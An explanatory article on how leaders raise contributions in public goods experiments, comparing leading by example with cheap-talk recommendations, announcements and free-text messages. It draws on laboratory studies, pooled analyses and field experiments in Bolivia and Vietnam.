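# Leading by Words and Leading by Deeds in Cooperation Experiments

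## The public goods game and two ways to lead it

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common project. The experimenter increases the total contributed and divides it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Economists and psychologists use the game to study voluntary efforts with shared benefits, such as teamwork or cuts in greenhouse gases.

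In some versions of the game, one member is the leader and speaks or contributes first. The other members, the followers, decide how much to give after hearing the leader's message or seeing the leader's contribution. These experiments test whether a group gives more when the leader says what to give or when the leader gives first.

### The payoffs

Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, an experiment with free-text messages, used groups of four. Each member receives 25 tokens per round and contributes some number *c* between 0 and 25. Member *i* then earns

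π*ᵢ* = (25 − *cᵢ*) + 0.4 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄)

The first part is what the member kept, and the second is the member's income from the project. The game is linear because every token has the same effect, however many tokens are already in the project.

The figure 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount each member, including the giver, gets back from one token in the project. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6, but the group gains because the token pays 0.4 to each of four people, or 1.6 in all. Everyone earns 25 if nobody gives, whereas if everyone gives everything, the project holds 100 tokens and everyone earns 40. Free riding means contributing nothing while sharing in what the others contribute.

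In repeated games, people give more when the return is larger. In *Public Goods*, a survey of the early experiments, Ledyard (1993) credits Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas with the first systematic study of this effect. In their ten-round games, people contributed an average of 26% of their tokens when the return was 0.3 and 58% when it was 0.75. The effect may depend on repetition, since *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports no such rise when people decide only once.

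### What a leader can say or do

Leading by deeds, which most papers call leading by example, means making a binding contribution that followers see before they decide. Leading by words means sending followers a nonbinding message that costs nothing. Dannenberg (2015) studied both in *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments*. Leaders either contributed before the others or made a nonbinding pledge before all players contributed at the same time.

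A leader's message can recommend what the others, or everyone, should contribute, or announce what the leader intends to contribute. *Words versus Actions as a Means to Influence Cooperation* (Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues, 2011) compares an announcement with a binding commitment by the first mover. Of the two kinds of message, only an announcement can turn out to be false, but a leader who recommends 25 and gives nothing will still look like a hypocrite. A leader who writes freely can combine the two and add arguments.

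Game theorists call all such messages cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable messages that may affect what the listener believes. "Cheap" refers only to sending the message. If listeners respond, everyone's earnings can change substantially, as the last row below shows.

| What happens | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
|---|---|---|
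| Nobody gives | 25 | 25 |
| Everyone gives 25 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Leader gives 25, followers give nothing | 0.4 × 25 = 10 | 25 + 10 = 35 |
| Leader announces 25 but gives nothing; followers believe it and give 25 each | 25 + 0.4 × 75 = 55 | 0.4 × 75 = 30 |

A leader who gives 25 tokens alone ends up with 10, which is 15 less than from giving nothing. A leader who only announces a contribution faces the same difference. Once the followers have decided to give 25 each, the leader earns 40 by keeping a promise to give 25 and 55 by breaking it. Because giving always leaves the leader 15 tokens worse off, an actual contribution is hard to fake and a promise is hard to trust. In a single round, the deceived followers still earn 30 each, more than the 25 they would have had if nobody gave. Any harm from the lie beyond the unequal split therefore comes from what the followers do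 afterwards.

Each extra token from a follower returns 0.4 to the leader, so the leader recovers the 15 tokens only if the gift of 25 leads followers to contribute at least 15 / 0.4 = 37.5 tokens that they would otherwise have kept. That is 12.5 from each of the three followers, or half a token per follower for every token the leader gives. If the return were 0.75, the leader would lose a net 6.25 tokens on the same gift and would need only about 8.3 extra tokens from followers to recover them. Leaders therefore make very different sacrifices in experiments with different returns.

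### Why selfish players should ignore both

Suppose every player cares only about their own money and knows that the others do too. In a game played once, a player loses 0.6 on each token they contribute. The loss is the same whatever the others do, so contributing nothing is always the player's best choice (a dominant strategy).

Leading by deed does not change this. A follower who sees the leader give 25 tokens receives 10 tokens from that gift whether or not they give anything, and still loses 0.6 tokens on each token they give. The leader can foresee this and so gives nothing.

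A leader's words should not move selfish players either, but the reason is slightly different. Farrell and Rabin judge a message about intentions by two tests. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If two people want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both tests, since she has no reason to lie and, once believed, has a reason to go there. "I will give 25" fails both tests among selfish players. A leader who plans to give nothing wants to be believed as much as an honest one does, and being believed does not reduce her loss from giving. Even a follower who is certain that the leader will give 25 has no selfish reason to match it. A recommendation does not change this, because followers still lose 0.6 on each token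 they give.

Repeating the game a known number of times does not help cooperation. In a ten-round game, everyone free rides in the last round because no rounds follow it. Behavior in round nine therefore cannot influence round ten, so everyone free rides in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

But this argument holds only if everyone is sure that everyone else is selfish. Koukoumelis and colleagues point out that a selfish player who suspects that some others will reciprocate may gain by contributing early to keep them contributing, then free riding near the end. So a generous first move in a repeated game may be self-interested. Researchers also run one-shot experiments because they remove that motive.

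### Conditional cooperation and the usual decline

Real participants give much more than nothing. Ledyard illustrates this with four students who each have $5 and put money into envelopes. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it evenly among them. Selfish students would contribute nothing, while the group would earn the most if they contributed all $20. According to Ledyard's summary of the evidence, total contributions usually fall between $8 and $12.

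Conditional cooperation is a large part of the explanation. Conditional cooperators contribute more when they expect others to contribute more. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr devised the standard way of measuring this in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), where they classified half of their subjects as conditional cooperators and a third as free riders.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same method with 140 students in Zurich, who had 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Every student first stated a plain contribution, then filled in a table showing how much they would give if the other three gave 0 on average, 1 on average, and so on up to 20. In each group, a random draw picked one member whose table would count, while the plain contributions of the other three counted, so any line of the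 table could cost real money. Because each line fixes what the others give, the answers show what a person wants to do given the others' behavior, separately from what that person expects the others to do.

By this measure, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less. The remaining 10% fitted no pattern. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern. Unconditional giving was very rare. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a meta-analysis that puts conditional cooperators at 61.3% and free riders at 19.2%.

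If most followers give according to what they expect of others, a leader who raises their expectations, whether by a deed or a believable message, should also raise their gifts. Conditional cooperation also makes cheap talk more believable. Farrell and Rabin remark that people playing for moderate stakes often treat a social dilemma as a coordination game, in which each wants to cooperate provided the other does. For a leader with such preferences, "I will give 25" is self-committing, because if the followers believe it and give, the leader wants to give too. But a free rider can send the same message, and the followers cannot see which kind of leader they have. The message's credibility is how far they expect it to be true or acted on.

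Conditional cooperation is also imperfect. People on average only partly match what others give, which makes a leader's task harder. The average contribution table in Fischbacher and Gächter comes to about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for every token the others give on average. Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects 8 tokens from the others, roughly where the Zurich groups started. Each then gives about 4.4. If they all expect 4.4 next time, they give 2.8, and then 2.1. Contributions collapse even though no one in the group is a free rider. If everyone had matched their expectations exactly, contributions would have stayed at 8.

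Contributions fall more slowly in actual groups, because people revise their expectations only partway toward what they have just seen. But average contributions usually do fall. In the leaderless groups of Koukoumelis and colleagues, they fell from 57.1% of the tokens in the first round to 18.8% in the tenth. Fischbacher and Gächter saw a fall in all six of their sessions. James Andreoni had found that contributions recover when the experimenter restarts the game. That would be odd if they fell only because participants gradually learn that free riding pays, as an older explanation held.

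The same estimates allow a rough check on whether leading by deeds can pay. To break even, the leader needs each follower to give an extra half token for every token the leader gives. The tables imply an increase of only 0.425, even if followers expect everyone to give as much as the leader. In the ten rounds of real play, contributions depended more on expectations than the tables implied, and combining Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates gives about 0.77, well above the half token needed. This higher figure is optimistic, because a single gift may well raise expectations of the whole group's giving by less than one for one. It is therefore hard to predict from these estimates whether a generous leader will end up richer or poorer.

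Averages also hide groups that never decline. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, ran ten rounds with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, in fixed groups of five. Contributions separated early into a high path and a low one, and the two rarely converged later. Groups in which about 60% of players gave more than the average in the first few rounds were very likely to finish on the high path. These games had no appointed leader, so they do not show that one person can move a group onto that path, but they suggest that raising contributions at the start could help more than raising them by the same amount in round eight.

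Researchers dispute how much of this giving is cooperation, because some participants may misunderstand the game. Wang and colleagues reported that only 2.5% to 4% of their participants misunderstood it after a compulsory quiz. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that in one of those experiments, 74% still got another comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. The dispute matters especially for leading by words, because a message that explains the payoffs may change what followers understand as well as what they expect of each other. A rise in contributions alone is not enough to distinguish these two effects.

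### How to read the experiments

Researchers randomly assign participants to treatments, which are versions of the experiment that ideally differ in only one feature. The version without a leader is the baseline, and the effect of leadership is the difference in contributions between the treatment with a leader and this baseline. The comparison is essential because contributions tend to fall anyway. A led group that drops from 60% to 40% has done well if leaderless groups drop to 20%. Finding that followers give more when their leader gives more doesn't show that leadership raises contributions, because followers may also give less when their leader gives less, with no gain on average.

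An experiment provides less evidence than its number of participants suggests. Koukoumelis and colleagues had 72 participants in each of their ten-round treatments, who made 720 contribution decisions, but they count these as only 18 independent observations, one per group. Group members see one another's contributions after every round and react to them, so one generous or selfish person can affect all forty of the group's decisions. Treating those decisions as independent in the statistical analysis would make chance differences between groups look like effects of leadership.

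The independent unit of observation differs in other designs. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled their groups every round, which let one person's influence spread through the session, so they treated each session as one unit. This left them with six independent observations. In a leaderless game played once, each person decides before seeing anyone else's choice and can count as a separate unit. This is less clear when a leader sends a message, because everyone in the group reads the same text. Koukoumelis and colleagues counted individuals in their one-shot treatments, 32 in each, but they also checked the results against group averages and found them qualitatively the same.

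These experiments have 18 groups per treatment, and often fewer, so they can reliably detect only fairly large differences. If one finds no significant difference between words and deeds, the two may be equally effective, or there may have been too few groups to detect a difference.

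## Leading by deeds: giving first where others can see

A deed must bind the leader, cost the leader money and be visible to followers before they decide what to give. In *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, a field experiment in Bolivia, Jack and Recalde (2014) also require that the leader give only once. Leaders who could give more later might start low and wait to see what others did.

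To lead by deed, a leader must contribute where followers can see it before they choose their own contributions. In many repeated games, players learn at the end of each round what the others gave. That information can affect the next round, and it shows whether a leader kept a promise, but it comes too late to change what followers give in the current round.

A record of past giving is not a deed either, because a leader who gave generously for nine rounds can still keep everything in the tenth. A follower who sees a deed knows what the leader has done, but still has to guess what the other followers will do.

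### Why followers might respond

Giving first can raise others' giving partly because it changes what followers expect. In a group of four, each follower has three others to consider, including the leader. If the leader gives 12 tokens more than a follower expected, the average the follower expects from those three rises by 4 tokens, even if the follower thinks nobody else will react. It rises further if the follower expects the others to follow the leader too. Most people are conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more, so they should then increase their own giving.

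Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, a pooled analysis of laboratory experiments, model a version of this idea by assuming that some people dislike earning more or less than others. Such a person contributes only if they expect the share of free riders to be below some threshold. In a group of *N* people, seeing the leader contribute multiplies the share of free riders a follower will tolerate among the remaining followers by (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 2), which is 2 in a group of three, 1.5 in a group of four and 1.25 in a group of six. Seeing the leader give nothing lowers the threshold. In this model, going first can reduce followers' contributions as well as increase them, and each leader's choice matters less to followers in a larger group.

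Followers may also reciprocate. If the leader gives 25 tokens at a return of 0.4, each follower receives 10, and some may want to repay the leader regardless of what they expect the others to give. They may also punish a leader who gave nothing by keeping their own tokens.

A third possibility is that the leader knows something the followers don't. Benjamin Hermalin proposed in 1998 that a leader who knows a project's value can convince others by contributing to it, because giving to a poor project would waste the leader's own money. Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund tested this in 2007 by comparing groups in which only the leader knew the return with groups in which everyone knew it. *How to Select the Leader in a One-Shot Public Goods Game* (Xu, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) reports that the 2007 study found leading by example worked through information and not through reciprocity.

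In the standard public goods game, everyone knows the return. If information were the only mechanism, leaders would make no difference there.

### The pooled evidence

Leaders make a difference on average. Eisenkopf and Kölpin identified 20 suitable experiments, obtained usable data from 14, and combined the original data, which makes modest effects easier to detect. In all 14, leaders were chosen at random and groups stayed together throughout. Eleven also had a leaderless baseline, and these supplied 369 groups, 190 with a leader and 179 without. Nine of the eleven took place in Germany, so the data come largely from German students.

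Having a leader raised contributions by 12.7 percentage points, measured as a share of what each person could give. Adjusting for differences such as group size and the return on contributions lowered the estimate to 11.0 points, with a standard error of 2.5. In a game with 25 tokens, that is about 3 more tokens per person per round.

The gain also lasted as the game went on. Contributions fell by about 0.9 points per round in leaderless groups and by about 0.4 in groups with a leader, so the gap widened. But the difference in trends is no longer significant when one large experiment is excluded. It is safer to conclude that leaders raise contributions early and the gap remains, while contributions decline in both kinds of group.

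Results varied greatly between experiments. Groups with a leader gave 31 points more than leaderless groups in one experiment and 8 points less in another. Overall, they gave less in three of the eleven experiments. Leaders tended to help where leaderless groups gave little. Groups with a leader gave more in all six comparisons where the leaderless baseline was below 40%, but in only two of the six with a higher baseline. Part of this pattern may be chance, because a baseline that happens to come out low makes any leader look effective.

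Group size seems to matter too. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply a gain of about 17 points in groups of three, 11 in groups of four and almost nothing in groups of six. Their model gives no clear prediction about group size, because in a larger group the leader has less influence on each follower but gains more when followers respond. Few of the experiments used groups larger than four, and the leaderless groups of six already gave 68% to 77% of their tokens, which left leaders less room to raise contributions.

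Groups also gave 13 to 17 points more when they kept the same leader than when the leader changed between rounds. That comparison is mostly between different experiments. Werner Güth and colleagues compared fixed and rotating leaders within one experiment and found no significant difference.

### What followers expect of each other

Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, measured followers' beliefs directly. They divided 96 students at the University of Erfurt into 24 groups of four, half of which had a leader. The groups played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. After seeing the leader's contribution, each follower estimated what the other two followers would give on average, and earned more for a more accurate estimate.

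In the first round, followers of generous leaders expected more from each other, and they gave about as much as they expected the others to give. In later rounds, an extra token from the leader raised a follower's estimate of what the other followers would give by 0.37 tokens, while an extra token that those followers had given in the previous round raised it by 0.52. A leader who starts low therefore has trouble raising contributions later, because the followers have already seen each other give little. Groups that began high tended to stay high, but with only 12 groups that had a leader, this correlation was borderline (p = 0.056).

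Followers' beliefs about what the others would give seem to explain much of the leader's influence. Followers gave about as much as members of leaderless groups who expected the same amount from the others. If followers had also been repaying the leader, their giving might have differed from that of the leaderless groups. But the comparison doesn't rule out reciprocity, since followers could have given more to reward generous leaders and less to punish stingy ones, and the two effects could cancel out on average.

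These estimates also suggest that a leader who gives more would probably lose money in a single round but might profit by continuing. Together, the leader's effect on beliefs and the effect of beliefs on giving imply that one extra token from the leader raises each follower's contribution by about 0.34 tokens in the same round, less than the half token the leader needs to break even. If the leader keeps giving the extra token, the followers also see each other giving more, and the effect grows to about 0.54 in the second round and levels off near 0.78. This rough calculation assumes that average relationships in the data would hold for a leader who deliberately gave more.

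Despite this influence, groups with a leader did not give more than leaderless groups. They averaged 9.64 tokens, compared with 10.24 in leaderless groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.603). Leaders gave 54% of their tokens, barely more than the 51% that people gave in leaderless groups. Leaders were chosen at random, so some set a good example and some a bad one, and followers responded to both. The experiment is good evidence that followers react to what a leader does. It also suggests that appointing someone to go first achieves little unless that person is more generous than the group would otherwise have been.

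### How much of the increase comes from followers

A group's total contributions can rise simply because its leader gives more. To tell whether the leader's example influenced the followers, researchers have to compare what the followers gave with what people gave when they had no leader.

*Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?* (Zhang, Elvis and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 160 Chinese students. It had four versions, each with ten groups that played 32 rounds. When chance picked a new leader each round, groups as a whole gave significantly more than in the baseline (p = 0.028), but followers alone did not (p = 0.131). Followers still gave about a third more than people in the baseline, and an experiment with ten groups per version can easily miss a real effect of that size. Followers gave roughly twice as much again when leaders could also pay to reward or punish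 them, but those leaders were doing more than setting an example.

Xu and colleagues reshuffled their groups every round so that leaders could not build relationships with particular followers. Groups with a randomly chosen leader gave somewhat more than the baseline groups, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.098). The evidence is even weaker than this p-value suggests, because the test treats the groups in each round as independent, although the same 16 people kept meeting one another and each version ran in only two sessions.

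The table gives average contributions as a percentage of what each person had. For the pooled data, the baseline comes from 11 experiments and the other figures from all 14.

| | No leader | All members of groups with a leader | Leaders | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenkopf and Kölpin, pooled | 38 | 51 | 60 | 48 |
| Gächter and Renner | 51 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 23 | 38 | 59 | 31 |
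| Xu and colleagues | 30 | 39 | 56 | 34 |

The pooled averages imply that in a group of four, followers supply nearly 60% of the extra money and the leader the rest. The followers' share is just under 40% in Zhang and colleagues and about a quarter in Xu and colleagues. So leading by deeds seems to raise followers' contributions, but by less than the group totals suggest.

The same averages suggest that leaders roughly break even while followers gain. With 25 tokens each and a return of 0.4, people giving at the pooled rates would earn 30.7 tokens without a leader. With a leader, each follower would earn 33.4 and the leader 30.4. Leaders did worse in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, earning 20.3 tokens per round, compared with 22.8 in the baseline and 26.0 for followers. Gächter and Renner call the leader's disadvantage the "leader's curse". Their leaders gave less over time, which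 is a problem because leading by deeds works best when the leader keeps giving.

Unequal benefits also make it harder to lead by example. In a Munich experiment from Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pool, two members of each group had a return of 0.8 and two had a return of 0.4. Groups with an appointed leader gave 43% of their tokens and leaderless groups gave 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When a high-return member led, the other high-return member gave about 0.6 tokens more for each extra token from the leader, but low-return members gave only about 0.15 more. The low-return members may have felt that the people who gained most from the project should pay most of its cost.

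Letting people choose whether to lead also has a drawback, because followers notice when someone declines. In one version of their experiment, Xu and colleagues picked a member at random and asked whether that person would go first. Groups gave 11.0 tokens per person when the member agreed and 3.8 when the member refused, compared with 6.1 in the baseline. Some of this gap arises because generous people are more likely to agree, but groups whose member refused still gave less than groups in which nobody was asked.

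### Leaders in Bolivian villages and Vietnamese firms

Leaders in laboratory experiments are strangers with no authority, but Jack and Recalde studied leaders whom the followers knew. In 52 rural communities in Bolivia, they paid 580 people 35 bolivianos each for completing a survey, then invited them to give some of it toward environmental books for the local school. In one version, everyone gave privately. In the other two, either a randomly chosen villager or the elected community president gave first and announced the amount, and the rest then gave privately behind a cardboard partition. Nobody could see what a follower gave, so followers had little reason to fear the president's disapproval.

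When the president led, a group's total contribution rose by about 9 bolivianos from an average of 43, roughly enough for one more book. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.2. Randomly chosen leaders had no detectable effect on the total.

Nearly all of the increase came from the presidents themselves. Presidents who led gave 14.3 bolivianos on average. Their followers gave 7.8, the same as people gave in the private version.

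But this average combines responses in opposite directions. When the president gave at least 10 bolivianos, followers were 15 percentage points more likely than people in the private version to give at least 10 themselves. When the president gave less than 10, they were 18 points less likely to do so. The presidents chose their own contributions, so other differences between generous and stingy presidents may explain some of this. Even so, the result resembles the one from Erfurt, where followers also moved toward the leader's example, whether it was good or bad.

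Jack and Recalde also tested Hermalin's idea by letting half of the participants, always including the leader, inspect the books beforehand. Followers who had not seen the books responded more strongly to the president's gift, as the theory predicts. Those who had seen them also moved their own gifts toward it, so the president's knowledge of the books cannot be the whole explanation.

In *The Ripple Effect of Managerial Behavior*, Nguyen and Kim studied 320 small Vietnamese firms, most with fewer than ten employees. The managers first played a public goods game among themselves. Employees later played the same game with one another, and in some firms they first learned what a manager had given. The manager's choice was binding and costly, but the money went to other managers, so employees had no gift to repay and the contribution could affect them only as an example.

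Managers gave 3.6 to 3.8 points more, out of 50, when they knew that their own employees would see their choice. Being watched may also have led the Bolivian presidents to set a better example.

Even in firms where employees saw no example, each extra point from the manager went with 0.25 extra points from the employees. Since the manager's choice could not have influenced them, this presumably reflects similarities between managers and staff in the same firm. The figure was 0.60 where employees saw their own manager's choice and knew whose it was, and 0.73 where they saw it but did not know. Compared with the 0.25 baseline, seeing the example thus added 0.35 and 0.48 respectively. Nguyen and Kim suggest that the effect was smaller for named managers because employees suspected them of trying to look good. These figures show that employees gave more after a generous example than after a stingy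 one, but they do not show that examples raised giving overall.

Other employees saw the choice of a manager from a different firm. For them the figure was 0.43, which was 0.18 above the 0.25 found without an example, but the increase was not significant. Nguyen and Kim conclude that employees respond less to a stranger than to their own manager. This is doubtful, because similarities within a firm cannot explain a link between employees and an outside manager, so there is no reason to subtract the 0.25. If the 0.43 refers to the choice the employees saw, all of it may be due to the stranger's influence, which would make the stranger's example about as effective as their own manager's.

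Nguyen and Kim also report that a generous example from an employee's own manager was associated with higher sales per employee a year later. That would be a remarkable result from showing one number to about five employees in each firm, and it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

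## Leading by words: recommendations, announcements and arguments

Leaders who give first often earn less than their followers. A leader who only talks decides what to give at the same time as everyone else, so talking costs nothing extra. Cooper et al. (2024) describe the idea that words alone can move followers to costly action as relatively new to economics. The few experiments differ greatly in what the leader can say and in their results.

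### Three messages

In the game with four players, 25 tokens each and a return of 0.4, a leader might write "everyone should give 20," "I will give 20" or "if we all give 25, we each earn 40."

A recommendation such as "Everyone should give 20" gives the whole group one number, and if the message is public, each follower knows that the others have read it too. If a follower had expected 8 tokens from each of the other three and now thinks they will all follow the recommendation, the average she expects from them rises by 12 tokens. The recommended number also affects earnings, because if everyone gives 20, each earns 37, which is 3 less than if everyone gives 25.

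A follower who fully believes the announcement "I will give 20" learns what only one of the three other players plans to give. The average contribution she expects rises by only 4 tokens, unless she thinks the other followers will respond to the announcement too.

"If we all give 25, we each earn 40" is an argument. Any follower can check it against the payoff formula, but it is true whatever the leader plans to do, so it gives no information about what anyone will contribute. It also omits that a player who keeps everything while the other three give 25 earns 55. A selfish follower therefore has no reason to contribute after hearing it. The argument could still sway someone who wants the group to do well and has not worked out the sums, or someone who takes it as a hint that the leader will give 25.

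Leaders who can write freely usually mix these types of message. Some experiments isolate one type, while others compare announcements with deeds or let followers see how much the person making a recommendation gives.

### A number from a person or a computer

Levy, Padgitt and colleagues (2011), in *Leadership, cheap talk and really cheap talk*, studied leaders who could only suggest how much to contribute. Some groups elected their leader, others had one chosen at random, and others received suggestions from a computer.

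Suggestions from human leaders significantly influenced how much group members gave, whether or not the group had elected the leader. Identical suggestions from a computer had no effect.

Human suggestions also acted as an upper bound on contributions, so a modest recommendation is risky. A recommendation that everyone give 20 may raise the contribution of a follower who would have given 5, but it may also lower that of one who would have given 25. A leader can avoid this problem by recommending that everyone give everything.

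Levy and colleagues conclude that human leaders are uniquely able to establish norms that benefit the group. Their result at least counts against the simplest informational account, in which followers need only a common number to coordinate on. If that account were right, the computer's suggestions should have worked as well as a human leader's.

But followers can learn different things from the same number depending on who sends it. When a group member recommends 20, they learn that this person wants the group to cooperate and perhaps plans to give 20 as well. They learn nothing about the other players from a computer's recommendation. Each follower may also have ignored the computer because she expected the others to ignore it. So the experiment shows that the source matters, but not whether this is because people feel obliged to follow a person or because they expect others to follow one.

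Later experiments used computers that could chat with players as well as send a number. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people for a five-round game, normally in groups of five. Each player received 10 tokens per round, and the group had to contribute an average of 6 per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept that round. In some groups, each player made a provisional choice, chatted with an AI assistant that argued for giving, and then made a final choice.

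The assistants raised contributions more than a fixed written message did, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that argued for selfishness lowered contributions by a larger amount, and their effect lasted longer.

So a computer's words can change contributions when they include arguments fitted to the listener. However, it is easier to argue for giving in this game than in the standard one. A player whose 6 tokens decide whether the group reaches its target keeps 4 tokens by giving them. If the same player gives nothing, they have a one-in-five chance of keeping 10 tokens, so they can expect to keep only 2 on average. In a single round of the standard game, a selfish player never gains by giving.

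*Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) compared advice from people with advice from generative AI. People cooperated more after human advice, which raised contributions in a public goods game by 19%. But human advisers were also more specific and appealed more to norms, while the AI guided people through the reasoning and discussed risk and strategy. The human advice may have worked better because of its content, not its source.

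People do not seem to dismiss a group member just because it is an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups whose automated partner was labeled human gave only a few more tokens than groups whose partner was labeled AI. The partner contributed but gave no advice, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would accept an AI as a leader.

### Free-text messages

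Koukoumelis and colleagues gave their leaders much more freedom. One randomly chosen member of each group had up to four minutes to write to the other three. Leaders could not reveal who they were, threaten the others or offer them side payments. The experimenters screened every message for violations and never had to reject one. All four members then chose their contributions privately and at the same time, so nobody saw the leader give first.

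The experiment had three ten-round versions with 18 groups each. Leaders in one version wrote messages before every round, leaders in another wrote them only before the first round, and the baseline groups had no messages.

Contributions in the baseline groups fell from 57% of the tokens to 19%. In groups with messages, contributions began at about 90% and were still at 83% to 85% in the ninth round. By then, the median group with a leader gave all 25 tokens per person, while the median leaderless group gave about 6.

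Over all ten rounds, members of groups with a leader gave about 22 tokens on average, compared with 12.3 in the baseline. This gain of 38 to 40 percentage points is about three times the average gain from leading by deeds in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data. The two gains come from different experiments, so differences in participants or design may partly explain the gap. The higher contributions imply that people earned about 38 tokens per round instead of 32. Leaders also did not have to give first and risk giving alone.

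A single message from the leader worked about as well as a message before each of the ten rounds. Groups averaged 21.8 tokens with one message and 22.2 with ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). This is probably because the first message led to high contributions in the first round, and members could then see that the others were cooperating. Leaders who could keep writing had little to add. Most of their later messages asked the group to carry on or praised what it had done, and 27% were empty or contained no relevant argument.

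Cooperation weakened in the last round. In each version with messages, ten of the 18 groups gave everything through round nine. Five of those ten also gave everything in round ten in the version where the leader wrote once, but only one did in the version where the leader wrote every round. With so few groups, that difference may be due to chance. The drop in the last round suggests that some members had been giving partly to keep the others giving.

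To remove that motive, Koukoumelis and colleagues also ran a version in which people played only once for money, after six practice rounds. They raised the stakes to €10 for 25 tokens. The mean contribution was 6.9 tokens without messages and 14.6 with them, and the median rose from 5 to 17.5.

This is a gain of 31 percentage points, close to the 33-point gain in the first round of the repeated game. Leaders' words therefore seem to work about as well when there is no future cooperation to protect. The evidence is more limited, though, because it comes from eight groups, each with one message.

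The one-shot averages also hide a split between high and low contributions. With messages, more than half of the contributions were near the minimum or the maximum. If two members of a group give 25 and two give nothing, the givers earn 20 each and the free riders earn 45. The givers would have earned more if nobody had contributed, and in a single round they cannot respond.

### What the leaders wrote

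Research assistants classified the contents of each message. The table shows how often each kind of content appeared, as a percentage of messages.

| Content | Only message in ten rounds (18 messages) | First of ten messages (18 messages) | One-shot game (8 messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended contribution | 94 | 94 | 100 |
| Recommendation to give everything | 83 | 78 | 75 |
| Need for everyone to go along | 94 | 94 | 88 |
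| Calculation of the resulting earnings | 78 | 67 | 100 |
| Claim that this maximizes the group's earnings | 50 | 78 | 50 |
| Appeal to team spirit | 44 | 28 | 62 |
| Appeal to fairness | 22 | 17 | 12 |
| Promise of a specific contribution | 0 | 11 | 38 |

A typical message proposed that everyone give 25, stressed that this would work only if all four did so, and calculated what each would earn. Where leaders wrote only once, all ten groups that gave everything for nine rounds had received a message with these three elements. In four groups that did not consistently give everything, the leader had left out the recommendation, the calculation or both.

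The pattern has exceptions. One group received all three elements but gave everything only in rounds two to six. Another received no calculation but still gave everything for eight rounds.

When leaders wrote to their groups before every round, ten groups contributed fully through round nine. In all ten, the leader's first message recommended full contributions and stressed that everyone must take part. Three other groups did not get both points at first, and each reached full contributions once its leader combined them.

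These comparisons do not prove that the arguments caused the success. Leaders chose their own words, and those who understood the game well enough to write a clear calculation may also have been more willing to contribute. Almost every leader stressed that everyone needed to take part, so there were few messages without that argument to compare with. To find out which arguments matter, an experiment would have to assign them at random.

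Fewer leaders appealed to fairness, and fewer still made promises. Two of the 36 opening messages in the repeated games contained a promise to give a specific amount, as did three of the eight in the one-shot game.

Contributions rose sharply even when only one person could write, which made an exchange of promises impossible. Koukoumelis and colleagues conclude that groups can cooperate without mutual promises. This is surprising because many researchers thought that talk increases cooperation by letting people exchange promises. David Sally's 1995 review of earlier experiments found more cooperation when experimenters suggested that participants could make promises.

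Followers may nevertheless have taken the recommendation as a promise, since a group member who writes that all four should give 25 strongly implies that he or she will give 25 too. One group's experience fits this reading. Its leader gave less than the recommended amount in the first round, and the group still reached full contributions for the next three rounds. When the leader tried to free ride again, contributions fell sharply.

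### Bare numbers and preset messages

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, varied how people could communicate but kept the game the same. Groups of four students at Brown University played ten rounds with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Everyone could communicate, so the groups had no appointed leader.

In one version, members typed a "possible" contribution before each round and could revise it for up to 90 seconds as they watched the others' numbers change. In another, they used an anonymous chat room before rounds one, four and seven. In a third, they talked face to face for five minutes before the first round.

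| Communication | Groups | Average contribution out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4.75 |
| Numbers only | 11 | 4.68 |
| Chat room | 12 | 8.14 |
| Face to face | 8 | 9.62 |

Letting people exchange numbers before every round had no effect on contributions on average. Chat raised contributions by more than 70%, although members could not speak to one another or tell who in the room was in their group. About a quarter of the relevant chat messages discussed the best strategy, and most of the rest were commitments to it or attempts to build morale.

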